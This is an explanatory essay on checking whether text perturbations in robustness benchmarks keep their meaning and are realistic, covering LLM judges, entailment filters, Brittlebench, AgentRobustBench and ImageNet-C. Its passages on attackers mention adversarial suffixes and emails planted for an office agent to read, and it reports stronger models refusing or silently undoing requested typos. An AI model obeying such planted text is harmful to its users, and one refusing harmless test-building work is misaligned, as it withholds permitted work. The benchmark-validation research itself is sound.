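Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, ran about 560,000 metamorphic tests, which compare a model's outputs on related inputs and need no gold answer. The tests covered 36 kinds of change and three large language models, including a 2023 version of GPT-4. The outputs broke the expected relation in 18% of tests. The researchers checked 967 of these violations by hand and judged 62% to be real faults. The 62% is not an estimate for all violations, because they sampled three from each combination of model, task and kind of change, which gave rare kinds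 as much weight as common ones.

Changes to the input were the most common source of false positives. In one case, a program meant to add a misspelling changed "capital" to "apitpul" in "What is the capital of Chile?" Other false positives came from comparing outputs. The software compared free-text answers by embedding similarity and failed to match "unknown" with a differently worded reply that meant the same thing. On a question about how Charles I and Charles II were related, a model failed the test for switching between "son" and "successor", although both are correct. A builder who checks only the perturbed inputs will miss these errors in comparing outputs.

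Cho and colleagues also reran the failing tests, for ten runs in total. Among the violations they had checked by hand, 21% of real faults recurred in all ten runs, compared with 46% of false positives caused by a bad input change. Rerunning tests helps rule out chance failures but doesn't help identify invalid items, which tend to fail the same way every time.

### Asking people

Builders measure every automatic check against human judgement, but raters' answers depend on the question they are asked. Earlier studies often asked how "similar" two texts were. Morris and colleagues argue that this inflates the scores of word-swapping programs, because people call two sentences similar when they share most of their words, even if the meaning differs. They asked about preserved meaning instead, though they did not measure how much the change of question affected the ratings. Their raters still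 disagreed a good deal. On average, only about five of the ten chose the most common of the five possible scores.

Raters who see the original next to the perturbed text can approve an item that nobody could answer from the perturbed text alone. Someone who reads "apitpul" next to "capital" knows at once what the writer meant, but the model gets only "apitpul". For the office agent, the better test is to show raters only the changed instruction and the finance list, and ask who should receive the email. If the perturbation removed "except" and a third of the raters include Dana, the item has no single gold answer.

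Huang and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both had people answer the changed items, which comes closer to testing the assumption behind the scoring rule. This check needs a control, because people also make mistakes on clean items and datasets contain wrong labels. Wang and colleagues accepted annotators who got at least 85% of a set of clean examples right, which leaves room for error. Huang and colleagues had two experienced annotators recheck 66 items where the label had changed although raters thought the meaning had not. A cleaner design would give the clean items to one group and the changed items to a comparable group, then compare their accuracy, as the benchmark does with models.

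### Similarity scores

Human checks are slow, so most builders use an automatic score at some stage. Embedding similarity takes the least compute, but it is well known for rating opposites as similar, because they appear in the same contexts. Huang and colleagues found a similarity of 0.846 between BERT's embeddings of "accept" and "reject", and 0.978 between "Tom" and "Jack". Comparing whole sentences makes this problem worse, because one changed word has little effect on the score when all the other words match.

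AEON, their scoring method, tries to correct for this by looking closely at the places where the texts differ. It finds each altered word, takes a patch of about five words or word-pieces around it, and compares that patch with the same patch in the original. The final score is

0.1 × lowest patch similarity + 0.2 × average patch similarity + 0.7 × whole-text similarity.

The surrounding words help show which meaning of a word is intended. "Charged" and "indicted" are near-synonyms in a courtroom, but one of the audited methods replaced "charged" with "indicted" in a question about leaving an iPhone plugged in after it is "100% charged". AEON gave a film review a score of 0.58 after "powerful" was changed to "terrible", below the 0.87 required for sentiment tasks. The threshold is higher for tasks about what follows from a sentence (0.90) and whether two questions match (0.91), because smaller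 changes of meaning can alter those answers.

With these thresholds and another for how natural the text reads, the false-alarm rate fell from 44.0% among the sampled failures to 26.2% among those that passed the filter. The thresholds seem to have come from the same human judgements used to test them, in which case the filter would probably do less well on new data.

### Entailment in both directions

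A different automatic check asks whether each text follows from the other. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Chen and Besenk (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, use a model trained to estimate the probability of this. For an original x and a changed version x′, their score is

M(x, x′) = min( P(x entails x′), P(x′ entails x) ),

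and they accept the change only if M is above a threshold.

The minimum is there because one direction is not enough. "The user wants the March budget sent to the finance list" entails "The user wants a budget sent to the finance list", but the second does not entail the first. If the two probabilities were 0.97 and 0.10, their average would be a middling 0.54, while the minimum is 0.10 and exposes the missing month. (An instruction has to become a statement like this before the check makes sense, since commands are neither true nor false.)

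The estimate is only as accurate as the model that makes it. One of Chen and Besenk's examples changes "It provides a fresh perspective" to "a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective". This change scores 0.65, although the original clearly does not entail that the perspective is terrible. Replacing "superb" acting with "good" acting scores 0.74. A threshold of 0.7 would reject the first change and accept the second, but a threshold of 0.6 would accept both.

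Even a perfect entailment model would reject some usable perturbations. Two-way entailment requires the original and perturbed texts to mean the same thing, while most benchmarks only need them to have the same gold answer. Any added fact fails the check because the original text does not entail it. This would rule out every test that adds an irrelevant detail, including the clause about the small kiwis, even when all readers agree on the answer.

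Entailment models also accept ungrammatical text, so Chen and Besenk add a second condition. They use a language model to measure how much less likely the changed text is than the original, and reject the change if the difference is too large. They report that human annotators agreed that most variants meeting both conditions kept their label.

### Language models as judges

Recent tools mostly use an LLM judge to decide whether a perturbation changed the meaning. Tran checked perturber, a library of 68 perturbations, by having Llama 3.3 70B compare 313 pairs of original and changed text, three times each. A judge that approves every pair would produce the same results as an accurate judge given perturbations that all preserve meaning, so Tran added two safeguards.

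One safeguard is edit distance, which measures how many characters have changed. A verdict of "same meaning" is informative only if the text has changed. Tran prefers edit distance to embedding similarity, which correlates with the judge's verdicts at 0.57 and so adds little information. Edit distance correlates with them at −0.37, which Tran calls nearly independent, though that understates the correlation. The other safeguard is a control group of changes meant to alter the content, such as hidden instructions. The judge found the meaning unchanged in 15% of these cases on average, against 67% for perturbations meant to preserve meaning.

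The gap shows that the judge can discriminate, but 67% is low for a set of changes that should all pass. Formatting changes and padding scored 100%, while word-level changes scored 74%. Tran attributes some of the low scores to the judge, which tended to reject texts with look-alike or decorated characters that a person could still read.

The judge also errs in the other direction, passing perturbations that change the meaning. In one of Tran's worked examples, it accepted a question beginning "Why did the capital of France" as equivalent to "What is the capital of France". The table cuts off the rest of the new question, but its answer is unlikely to be "Paris". Edit distance cannot catch this error because it shows only that the text changed. The percentages also come from just six source texts, so they could shift a good deal with others.

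This matters for Tran's examples of flipped answers, because the same judge decided that each changed question was equivalent to the original. The flips from swapping confusable words nearly cancel out in the average, but they are fairly safe evidence because readers easily correct "there" to "their". Flips that followed a free rewrite by a language model would need a human check.

### Rules that protect key words

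Builders can also prevent some damage before any judge sees the item. Perturber's program for deleting common words does not remove question words, negations or logical words. Romanou and colleagues block typos inside equations in their benchmark, Brittlebench. Such rules are easy to apply and predictable, but they cover only the cases the builder anticipated. In Brittlebench, splitting the phrase "greater than" still damaged the logic of a question, and deleting "of" or "to" left it unclear how two quantities were related.

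Builders can also use a rule to exempt a whole family of perturbations from checking. Wang and colleagues did not send distraction examples to their annotators because they considered these valid by definition. The examples add a random web address, or repeat "and true is true" five times at the end of a sentence. Neither addition changes any facts, but the dispute over irrelevant clauses shows that it is safer to ask readers whether the meaning has changed than to assume it hasn't.

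### Brittlebench: a careful audit and its limits

Romanou and colleagues count a change as meaning-preserving if the gold answer stays the same and the question keeps all the information needed to reach it.

They focused their audit on the four riskiest changes: typos, deleted common words, merged words and split words. GPT-5 judged 100 examples of each change on each of six benchmarks and flagged five of the 2,400 as having lost or altered something crucial, which gives the reported 99.8% preservation rate. Three experts also labelled 35 examples for each combination of change and benchmark, and their verdicts matched GPT-5's 94% of the time.

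The experts and GPT-5 disagreed on 6% of the examples, which is thirty times the reported fault rate of 0.2%. The experts checked 840 examples, so about 50 verdicts differed, but GPT-5 flagged only five examples in its entire set. If both comparisons used the same yes-or-no question, then nearly all of these disagreements were examples that the experts flagged as damaged and GPT-5 did not, and the true share of damaged items is nearer 5% than 0.2%.

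The difference matters because invalid items could explain at most 0.2 points of a drop if they make up 0.2% of the benchmark, but up to 5 points if they make up 5%. That is more than the 4.3 points by which typos lowered Claude Opus 4.5's average score. Romanou and colleagues also report an average embedding similarity of 0.962 between original and changed texts, but this is weak evidence that the meaning was preserved, because "Tom" and "Jack" score higher.

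The main results come from models released in 2024 and 2025. The table gives average accuracy on six multiple-choice benchmarks, and the drop caused by the most harmful change in each group:

| Model | Clean score | Worst word-level drop | Worst padding drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | 78.6 | 6.5 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning (2025) | 74.0 | 9.3 | 0.8 |
| Qwen 3 32B (2025) | 81.5 | 7.5 | 5.4 |
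| Qwen 3 8B (2025) | 78.5 | 8.5 | 16.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (2024) | 66.4 | 7.5 | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 43.5 | 9.4 | 21.6 |

Adding quotation marks around the prompt halved Llama 3.1 8B's score, which is good evidence of fragility because padding (quotation marks, spaces or blank lines) leaves every word intact. The word-level figures are less certain because, by default, each word has a 50% chance of receiving a typo, which is a high rate. Letting Claude Opus 4.5 reason step by step reduced its average loss under word-level changes only slightly, from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

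The audit does not cover everything that the benchmark measures. It looked at changes one at a time, but the benchmark also applies them in pairs, which lowered Qwen 3 8B's accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, by up to about 45%. Two edits that are harmless separately may together destroy a question's meaning. On programming tasks, models copied split words into their code, writing "numbe r" for "number", and the programs failed to run. A human programmer would probably repair the name, so it may be fair to count this as a failure, but it reflects trouble cleaning up the input more than a lack of programming skill.

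### How much of the variation comes from the wording

Brittlebench also divides the variation in a model's results into two parts. Let Y be 1 if the model answers a version of a question correctly and 0 if it doesn't, let D stand for the question and P for the version. Then

Var(Y) = Var_D( E_P[Y | D] ) + E_D[ Var_P(Y | D) ].

The item part, on the left of the plus sign, is large when some questions are reliably easy and others reliably hard. The prompt part, on the right, is large when a model answers one version of a question correctly and another version incorrectly. The brittleness score is the prompt part divided by the total.

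Suppose a model answers ten questions, each in four versions. It gets six right in every version, two wrong in every version, and two right in half of the versions. Its accuracy is 0.7, so the total variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Each of the two unstable questions has a variance of 0.25, so the prompt part is 2 × 0.25 / 10 = 0.05. The item part is the remaining 0.16, and the brittleness score is 0.05 / 0.21, or about 24%.

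Suppose a better model gets nine questions right in every version and one right in half of them. It has half as many unstable questions, and its prompt part falls to 0.025. But its total variance falls further, to 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, so its brittleness score is 53%. A steadier model can therefore get a higher brittleness score because it has few consistent failures left.

Romanou and colleagues report that the prompt part was roughly half of the total for most of the downloadable models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. It was over half on MMLU and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They suggest that many models now perform similarly on these benchmarks, so much of the remaining difference between them comes from sensitivity to wording. Because the score is a share, ranking models by it also requires knowing the absolute size of the prompt part.

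### What strict filters throw away

Stricter checks remove invalid items, but they also remove valid ones, which may be the most revealing. Morris and colleagues printed ten randomly chosen attempts to fool a film-review classifier. TextFooler succeeded on nine with the original limits and on one with the strict limits. Several of the eight lost examples were rightly removed, such as one that changed "hardly memorable" to "just memorable". But the strict limits also blocked a change from "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film". Few readers would take this as a change of opinion, yet it had flipped the classifier from 99% confidence in a negative review to 87% confidence in a positive one.

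So the fall in success from over 80% to under 20% combines two effects, and the experiment cannot separate them. The design is also partly circular, because the sentence filter used one version of BERT to decide which texts were close enough, and the classifier under attack was another version. A BERT-like model represents the edited texts that pass this filter much like the originals, so the classifier is less likely to change its answer. This overlap is probably not the main cause of the fall, because dropping the sentence filter raised success only to between 23% and 45%, while dropping the word filter, which did not use BERT, raised it to between 53% and 87%.

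Agreement rules have a similar bias. Wang and colleagues required four of five annotators to agree, which removed ambiguous items but also difficult items that had one right answer. A benchmark filtered this way measures robustness on questions that people find easy.

A made-up example shows how large the effect can be. A builder generates 150 perturbations, of which 60 are valid and easy, 40 are valid and hard, and 50 are invalid. A model is marked wrong on 3 of the easy items, 20 of the hard ones and 45 of the invalid ones, so its true failure rate on valid items is 23%. With no filter, the measured failure rate is 68 out of 150, or 45%, about twice the true rate. Now suppose a strict filter removes all the invalid items but also 30 of the hard ones. If the model fails half of the remaining ten hard items, as before, the measured failure rate is 8 out of 70, or 11%, about half the true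 rate.

Most audits would not reveal the second error, because they examine only the items the filter accepts. Chen and Besenk, for example, report the proportion of accepted variants that people judge valid, and a filter can score perfectly on that measure while discarding most of the valid items. To estimate the loss, a builder also has to ask people to judge a random sample of the rejected items, and then run the model on the ones they judge valid.

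## What makes a perturbation realistic

A perturbation can preserve an instruction's meaning and still be something no user would type. Suppose a builder adds random characters to the end of a request to the office agent: "Email the March budget to everyone on the finance list except Dana ]kq} vv7# zzp". A competent assistant would ignore the ending and send the same email, so the perturbation is valid. A failure would show a weakness in the agent, but an office manager choosing between agents would learn little from it because her staff don't write like that.

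Benchmark builders use "realistic" in four senses. A perturbation is human-looking if a reader would believe a person wrote the changed text. It is documented if someone has recorded that kind of change or fault in real use. It is true to rate if it appears in the benchmark about as often as it does in real use. It is feasible if the source of the input could physically or technically produce it.

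Many perturbations meet some of these standards and fail others. Each of Brittlebench's typos looks human, but the default setting aims to misspell half the words, which few people do. The error message "HTTP 429 Too Many Requests", which a web service sends when a program calls it too often, is documented and feasible but doesn't look human. If the office agent's address book can return only a list of names or an error code, the reply "Hmm, not sure who's on that list" looks human but isn't feasible. The random suffix is feasible, since anyone can type it, but it doesn't look human. In a robot test, a simulator can draw a cup at the edge of the table or hovering above it, but only the first is feasible.

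### Text that no person would write

Word-swapping programs often produce text that doesn't look human-written. TextFooler's "Gargantuan character interaction" is grammatical, but few reviewers would write it. Some of its other outputs are ungrammatical, such as "A grates, lanky flick" for "A grating, emaciated flick".

Word-swap attacks introduce different kinds of grammatical mistakes from those people make. Morris and colleagues ran a grammar checker on 3,115 pairs of original and altered texts from TextFooler and GeneticAttack. "A" or "an" appeared before a plural word 20 times in the originals and 294 times in the altered texts. Verb errors like "can't compares" rose from 25 to 328. When the researchers shuffled real film-review sentences with TextFooler's versions, judges told them apart 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Stricter limits on word swaps lowered this to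 58.8%.

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, asked 378 people to judge altered reviews. They used nine word-substitution programs to attack classifiers of film and business reviews, and kept altered texts of up to 50 words that had fooled the classifier. Participants first saw five altered texts mixed with five unrelated originals. For each text, they said whether the review was positive or negative, how clear it was, and whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. If they suspected a computer, they marked the words they thought it had changed. They then saw four more altered texts, were told how many words had been changed, and compared those texts with the originals.

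In Dyrmishi and colleagues' study, participants gave the correct label to 71.86% of the altered texts and 88.78% of the originals. The researchers conclude that people would put 28.14% of the altered texts in a different class, but participants also mislabelled 11.22% of the originals, so the alterations account for only about 17 points. The difference in suspicion was larger, as participants thought a computer had altered 60.33% of the altered texts and 21.43% of the originals. They found 45% of the changed words in the texts they suspected, and 52% when they knew how many to look for.

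The results for individual programs show that keeping the label and looking human are separate achievements:

| Source of the text | Correct label | Suspected of alteration |
|---|---|---|
| Original reviews | 88.8% | 21.4% |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% |

Participants labelled the Kuleshov program's texts correctly almost as often as unaltered texts, but found nearly two-thirds of the program's texts suspicious. BAE, which uses a language model to choose words that fit the sentence, raised less suspicion, but participants labelled its texts correctly only slightly more often than they would have by guessing. Filtering for meaning would therefore favour Kuleshov's texts, while filtering for natural style would favour BAE's.

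These suspicion rates are probably higher than they would be in everyday reading, because the questionnaire began by describing computer-altered text. Participants suspected 86.8% of the altered texts they found least clear but only 25.5% of those they found clearest, which is close to the rate for original texts.

The findings on grammar are harder to accept. Dyrmishi and colleagues report that participants were less suspicious of altered texts in which they saw grammatical errors (44.6%) than of those in which they saw none (73.0%). They also report that participants noticed fewer errors as the programs changed more words, although a grammar checker found more. Participants answered whether each text respected the rules of grammar, so "yes" meant no errors. If the analysis counted "yes" as a report of an error, that would explain both results.

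### AgentRobustBench: a source for every perturbation

Asking whether text looks human doesn't help judge whether a tool timeout is realistic, so builders of agent benchmarks rely more on documented evidence. AgentNoiseBench takes its types of noise from logs of real use. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) follows a stricter rule, tying each of its 22 types of perturbation to a published study or to a fault report on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and log problems.

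They made 3,522 perturbed versions of 199 single-request tasks from five tool-calling benchmarks. They sorted the perturbations by the parts of a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of an agent that acts on incomplete information. The agent receives an observation and chooses an action. A transition rule determines what happens next, and a reward measures how good the choice was.

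| Component | What changes | A fault report behind it | Usual drop, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation (4 types) | Typos in the request; rewording of the request, a tool's description or a parameter's description | A user's typo ended up in a tool name and crashed the program | Under 5 |
| Action (6 types) | An extra tool with the same name as the right one, or a similar function | Two servers offered tools with the same name, and the software hung | 10 to 20 |
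| Reward (6 types) | Names and descriptions that mislead the agent about a tool's cost or speed | A misleading description of a filter caused a search to return every record | About 40 |
| Transition (6 types) | An error message in reply to the agent's first tool call | A toolkit set no time limit by default, so agents waited forever | About 30 |

The 21 models were mostly small downloadable ones, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The only commercial model was OpenAI's o4-mini, which is well behind the best models of late 2026. Within the range tested, larger models were not always more robust. The 32-billion-parameter version of LoopTool had a higher clean score than the 8-billion version (77.9 against 71.4), but its score fell more under reward changes (50.9 points against 42.9) and transition faults (39.6 against 29.6).

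Observation changes had a small effect on average, but the typos among them lowered every model's score, by 3 to 13 points. Rewording the descriptions of tools and parameters changed most scores by less than three points in either direction.

The large average drop for reward changes needs more caution. The clean score covers all 199 tasks, but each reward change applies to only 116 tasks on average, partly because Zhou and colleagues could not apply these changes to one of the five source benchmarks. The drop therefore compares scores on different sets of tasks, and some of it may reflect which tasks remained.

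The two most damaging reward changes are also among the least well documented. Zhou and colleagues rechecked every fault report they cite and replaced two that described something else. They acknowledge that four types of perturbation still have no exactly matching report. Two of the four combine a misleading description with an abbreviated tool name. One model, MUA-RL-8B, scored 67.8 on clean tasks, 32.4 with a misleading description alone and 10.4 when the name was abbreviated as well.

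The scoring in the published example of this change is also doubtful. The user asks for the capital of Brazil, and the right tool is "country_info.capital". The perturbation keeps that tool on the list but adds "cou_info.cap" as the new gold answer, so a model that calls the original tool scores zero. As printed, the request includes no preference for a cheaper or faster tool, so it is unclear why the original tool is now wrong. If other items are like this one, some of the benchmark's largest drops don't reflect real failures.

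A genuine report can also describe a different situation from the one in the test. In the report behind the timeout test, the toolkit had no time limit, so the agent waited without receiving a message, whereas in the test it receives a clear message that the call has timed out. In the report behind the duplicate names test, the software froze, but in the test the software works and the model has to choose between the tools. Both reports show that such conditions arise in practice, but neither records a model making the mistake that the benchmark measures.

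Fault reports are also a skewed sample of what goes wrong, because programmers report what they notice, and a crash is easier to notice than a plausible wrong answer. Zhou and colleagues list eight documented failures that they have not yet included. These include tools that return out-of-date data and tools that report success without doing anything, which may be harder for an agent to detect than an error message.

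### A fault in every run

In the transition tests, the testing software intercepts the agent's first tool call in every run and returns one of six fixed error messages. The agent then has one more turn and scores only if it makes the correct call. In one run, a small model looking up a bank balance got a timeout error and asked the user for the access token again, although it already had the token and only needed to retry.

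Zhou and colleagues inject the fault at the same point in every run so that results for different errors are comparable. If faults occurred at random, one model might do better than another simply because it encountered fewer. Random faults would also waste most of the runs, since at a rate of 1%, 199 runs would contain about two faults.

This control means that the benchmark is not true to rate. The transition drop is the loss when a fault occurs, and the loss in ordinary use depends on how often that is. Let C be the success rate without a fault, P the success rate with one, and r the share of runs in which a fault occurs. Then

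success in use = (1 − r)C + rP, and the loss is r(C − P).

For o4-mini, the drop C − P was 27.6 points for transition faults and 9.0 for typos. If 1% of runs met a fault and 30% of requests contained typos like those in the test, faults would lower the average score by about 0.3 points and typos by 2.7, so typos would matter more. Zhou and colleagues did not measure the real rates, and without them a developer cannot use a ranking of drops to decide which weakness to fix first.

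A low failure rate per call can still matter in long tasks. If each call has an independent 1% chance of failing, an agent that makes 50 calls has about a 40% chance of at least one failure. The faults in the main tests affect only the first call. In a further test, where the timeout could recur up to three times, a 3-billion-parameter model's recovery rate fell from 47.7% to 14.6%. So although a fault in every run is harsher than ordinary use, the tests may be too gentle if the fault always clears after one call.

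Retrying is also the wrong response to some errors. One of the error messages is that the user's credentials are invalid or expired. Repeating the call with the same credentials would be pointless, and a competent assistant would tell the user about the problem, but the benchmark gives no credit for doing so.

### Noise written by language models

Language models can write perturbations quickly, but they don't reliably insert errors when asked. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-5 mini for paraphrases but switched to an older model, GPT-4o mini, for typos because stronger models tended to correct errors silently or refuse to insert them. A benchmark builder who overlooks this could end up with "typo" items that contain no typos, on which any model would look robust.

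The prompt required two to four typos per request, of the kinds fast typing produces, such as swapped letters and hits on neighbouring keys. One result was "Pleas tell me teh definiton of teh word 'hello'", with four errors in nine words. Each error is believable, but the same number of errors makes short requests much messier than long ones. The model was also supposed to leave names unchanged, but it wrote "Jonh" and "Dr. Smmith" in a request for a hospital appointment, and the agent needs those names to make the booking.

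Paraphrases have the opposite problem, because they may be too clean. Romanou and colleagues had GPT-4o paraphrase their questions in three ways, by changing the words, changing the sentence structure, or rewriting freely. The worst word-level changes cost the five models below between 6.5 and 9.3 points each, but the worst of the three paraphrases cost four of them less than one:

| Model | Worst paraphrase, drop in points |
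|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.9 |

Two older Llama models did slightly better on the paraphrases than on the original questions. Romanou and colleagues suggest that the models may be robust to rewording, or that the rewriting may have made the questions easier. Language models tend to standardise text they rewrite, and they may also do better on text that a model wrote.

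One version of the last idea is that models do best on text from their own family. GPT-5's result counts against this, since GPT-5 and GPT-4o both come from OpenAI. But GPT-5 also lost 3.7 points when the only change was extra spaces around punctuation, so much of its loss may have little to do with paraphrasing.

In the quality check, about 98% of three experts' ratings of GPT-4o's paraphrases were 4 or 5 out of 5, but a good paraphrase need not resemble what users write. For the office agent, a model might produce "Please send the March budget to all members of the finance list, excluding Dana," while a hurried employee might type "can u send finance the march budget, not dana tho". Both preserve the meaning, but success on the first is weak evidence of success on the second.

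Romanou and colleagues cite an earlier study by Sun and colleagues in which instructions paraphrased by people consistently lowered scores. This is consistent with model-written paraphrases being unusually easy, but the study used different models and reworded the instructions, not the questions. A direct test would give the same models human and machine paraphrases of the same questions.

### When the input comes from an attacker

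The main objection to the realism principle is that attackers aren't limited to what ordinary users write. A spammer will send gibberish if it gets past the filter. If builders admit only human-looking or documented perturbations, they may leave out inputs that an attacker would search for, such as the random suffix.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, offer a reply that keeps the principle but makes it relative. What counts as realistic depends on who produces the input and what they are able to do. They distinguish five sets of limits on an attacker:

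| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with a change that nobody can notice | No convincing example found |
| A given input with any change that preserves its content | A pirate crops a pay-per-view boxing match to escape automatic detection |
| Anything that seems genuine to a person | A television advert hides a command to a voice assistant |
| Anything that carries the required content | A spammer writes an email that must still deliver its advert |
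| Anything at all | A thief tries to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

Physical limits also restrict which perturbations are realistic. The thief may show the phone any physical object that its camera can see.

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product where an attacker would have to make a change no one would notice, and found none that convinced them. Yet more than fifty papers on defending models had adopted similar rules, under which the attacker receives a random input and may alter it only slightly. A common justification was that someone might subtly alter a stop sign to make a self-driving car crash. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker could instead cover the sign with a bag or knock it over, which takes no expertise and works from every angle. Signs also blow down in the wind, so the car has to cope with missing signs anyway.

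Their argument therefore frees security tests from having to resemble ordinary use, but it also rules out artificial attacks that no sensible attacker would choose. They ask anyone who studies a set of rules for security reasons to give at least one convincing scenario in which those rules apply.

Whether a random suffix is realistic depends on who could add it and why. An employee who just wants the agent to send the budget has no reason to add one. An employee trying to make the agent break a company rule might try any string that works, and nobody else has to see it. An outsider can't edit the employee's request but can send an email that the agent will later read. The same suffix could be realistic in an incoming email and unrealistic in the request, so a benchmark builder has to specify both the text and where it enters.

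Whether an attack has to look natural depends on who will see it. Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that clumsy fake news or phishing poses little threat, because it has to deceive a person after it gets past the software. The boxing match is different because its viewers want to see the fight and will put up with a badly cropped picture. Morris and colleagues make the same point about illegally shared PDFs, whose readers know the file has been altered and don't mind. Dyrmishi and colleagues accept that the right criteria vary with the threat.

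The realistic rate of faults also depends on whether there is an attacker. An unreliable network fails some of the time, but an attacker who finds an input that works can use it every time. Injecting a fault into every run is therefore a fair test of robustness to a hostile tool provider, even though it exaggerates the effect of ordinary outages.

Gilmer and colleagues criticise only research motivated by security, and they accept that small artificial changes can be useful for other purposes, such as studying how models generalise. A benchmark builder who uses such changes to predict performance in ordinary use needs evidence that the results do predict it.

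## Whether artificial perturbations predict failures in real use

To find out whether artificial perturbations predict failures in real use, researchers have to test the same models on both artificial and real changes. Artificial tests are easier to build because a program can blur a thousand photographs in minutes and keep the original labels, whereas someone has to find and label real blurry photographs. Builders who rely on artificial tests assume that models that do better on them also do better on real changes. Researchers usually check this by computing the Pearson correlation between the two sets of scores. It is 1 when the scores rise together in a straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation.

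A high correlation between artificial and real performance can still mislead. Good models tend to do well on everything, so two tests may correlate only because both reflect general accuracy, which the clean score already measures. An artificial test adds information only if it predicts real performance among models with similar clean scores. Correlation also doesn't measure whether the losses are the same size. If every model lost five times as much to artificial typos as to real ones, the two losses would correlate perfectly, but the artificial loss would overstate the real one by a factor of five.

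### ImageNet-C and newly collected photographs

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the best-known artificial benchmark for images. ImageNet-C applies 15 corruptions, each at five levels of severity, to the test photographs of ImageNet, a large collection sorted into 1,000 categories. Three corruptions are kinds of noise, four are kinds of blur, four imitate weather and light (snow, frost, fog and brightness), and the last four are contrast changes, stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression.

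To score a classifier on a corruption c, Hendrycks and Dietterich add up its error rates at the five severities and divide by the total for AlexNet, an early neural network:

CE(c) = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅).

The mean corruption error is a network's error rate relative to AlexNet's, averaged over the 15 corruptions and expressed as a percentage. ResNet-50, a standard later network, scored 76.7. On clean images, its error rate was 55% of AlexNet's (23.9% against 43.5%), so it lost much of its advantage on corrupted images.

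Hendrycks and Dietterich define robustness as average accuracy over corruptions, weighted roughly by how often each occurs in the real world, but their score weights all 15 corruption types equally. Blur from frosted glass counts as much as JPEG compression, although few people take photographs through frosted glass.

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested whether robustness to artificial changes carries over to unmodified photographs. The study ran 204 models under 213 conditions. One of its main tests on unmodified photographs was ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs that other researchers had collected by repeating ImageNet's original process.

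They first removed the effect of general accuracy. Let acc₁ be a model's accuracy on the standard test, acc₂ its accuracy on the new one, and β(x) the accuracy on the new test that is typical of ordinary models with standard accuracy x. A model's effective robustness is

ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁).

Suppose one model's accuracy falls from 80% on the standard test to 75% on the new photographs, and another's falls from 90% to 76%. If ordinary models with 80% standard accuracy reach 70% on the new photographs, and those with 90% reach 81%, then the first model has an effective robustness of +5 points and the second −5, even though the second scores higher on the new photographs.

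Taori and colleagues then looked at models with special robustness training or extra training data. Effective robustness to image corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. For adversarial attacks, the correlation was −0.05.

Adjusting for clean accuracy matters here. In *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) compared unadjusted drops in accuracy across 21 models. The drops on their sets of artificial corruptions had average correlations of 0.69 to 0.79 with the drops on ImageNetV2. They report that the models had comparable clean accuracies, but the models range from the small ResNet-18 to a far larger network trained on much more data, so general accuracy may explain part of the correlation.

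The low figure of 0.24 has its own weakness, because the models varied too little for any test to predict much. Ordinary models lay almost exactly on the trend line for ImageNetV2, and at best the extra training data reduced the drop in accuracy from 8.6 to 7.5 points. When models barely differ on the real test, even a good artificial test will correlate weakly with it.

### Blurry photographs

Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, disputed the conclusion with a more direct comparison. They searched the photo site Flickr for ImageNet category names together with the word "blurry" and collected 1,000 photographs. They then compared ten models' errors on these photographs with their errors on ImageNet-C's four artificial blurs. Some of the models had trained on deliberately distorted images, produced by methods called AugMix and DeepAugment. These are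 seven of the ten:

| Model | Clean error, % | Artificial blur error, % | Real blur error, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 65 | 58.7 |
| with more training images | 22.4 | 59 | 54.8 |
| with AugMix | 22.5 | 54 | 54.4 |
| with DeepAugment | 23.3 | 55 | 54.2 |
| with both | 24.2 | 45 | 51.7 |
| with adversarial training | 46.2 | 74 | 71.6 |
| ResNet-152, a larger network | 21.7 | 58 | 54.3 |

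Across all ten models, the published error rates on the artificial test and on real blurry photographs have a correlation of about 0.88. General accuracy can't explain the best result, because combining AugMix and DeepAugment cut the error on real blurry photographs by 7 points while leaving the error on clean images almost unchanged. The artificial test exaggerated this improvement, showing a 20-point drop in error.

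The two findings are compatible because they concern different real changes. A blurry photograph has lost fine detail, whether a camera or a program blurred it. ImageNetV2 differs from ImageNet in which photographs people collected, and none of the 15 corruptions imitates that difference. Hendrycks and colleagues also cite an analysis that attributes much of the ImageNetV2 drop to statistical bias in how its images were selected. Correcting for the bias reduced a drop of 11 to 14 points to an estimated 3.6 points.

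Hendrycks and colleagues found the same limit in another experiment, in which they trained networks to recognise types of business from Google Street View pictures of shopfronts in the United States, Canada and Mexico. A ResNet-50 made errors on 27.2% of new pictures from those countries and on 56.7% of pictures from France, where the buildings look different. AugMix lowered the error rate on French pictures only to 55.4%, and DeepAugment raised it to 59.1%. However, combining the two methods cut the error rate on paintings, toys and other renditions of ImageNet objects from 63.9% to 53.2%.

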